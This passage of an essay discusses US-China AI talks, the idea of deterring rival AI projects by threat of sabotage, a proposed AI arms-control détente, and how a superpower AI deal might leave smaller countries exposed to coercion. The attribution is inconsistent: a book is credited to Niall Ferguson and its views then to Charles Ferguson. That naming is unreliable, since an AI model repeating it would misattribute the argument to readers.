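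The talks contain no clear sign of sabotage deterrence either. Hendrycks and colleagues think such deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is ready to attack its projects. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), mentions risks, benefits and incidents but contains no such threat. But China seems unwilling to depend on the United States. Bessent said it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, while it tries to develop its own.

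In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wants the two powers to go further and calls for a new détente built on AI arms control. He compares the present race with the nuclear one of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Charles Ferguson thinks such a treaty would fail because governments could easily hide software and training data from inspectors. But he believes the United States and China could keep some degree of peace among smaller countries if they were willing to cooperate.

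An agreement between the AI powers could make war between them less likely but leave small countries more exposed to coercion. In 1968 Johnson's hopes for Soviet cooperation softened his response to the invasion of Czechoslovakia. If Beijing needed American cooperation on AI safety, it would have a similar reason to protest only mildly if Washington coerced a third country.
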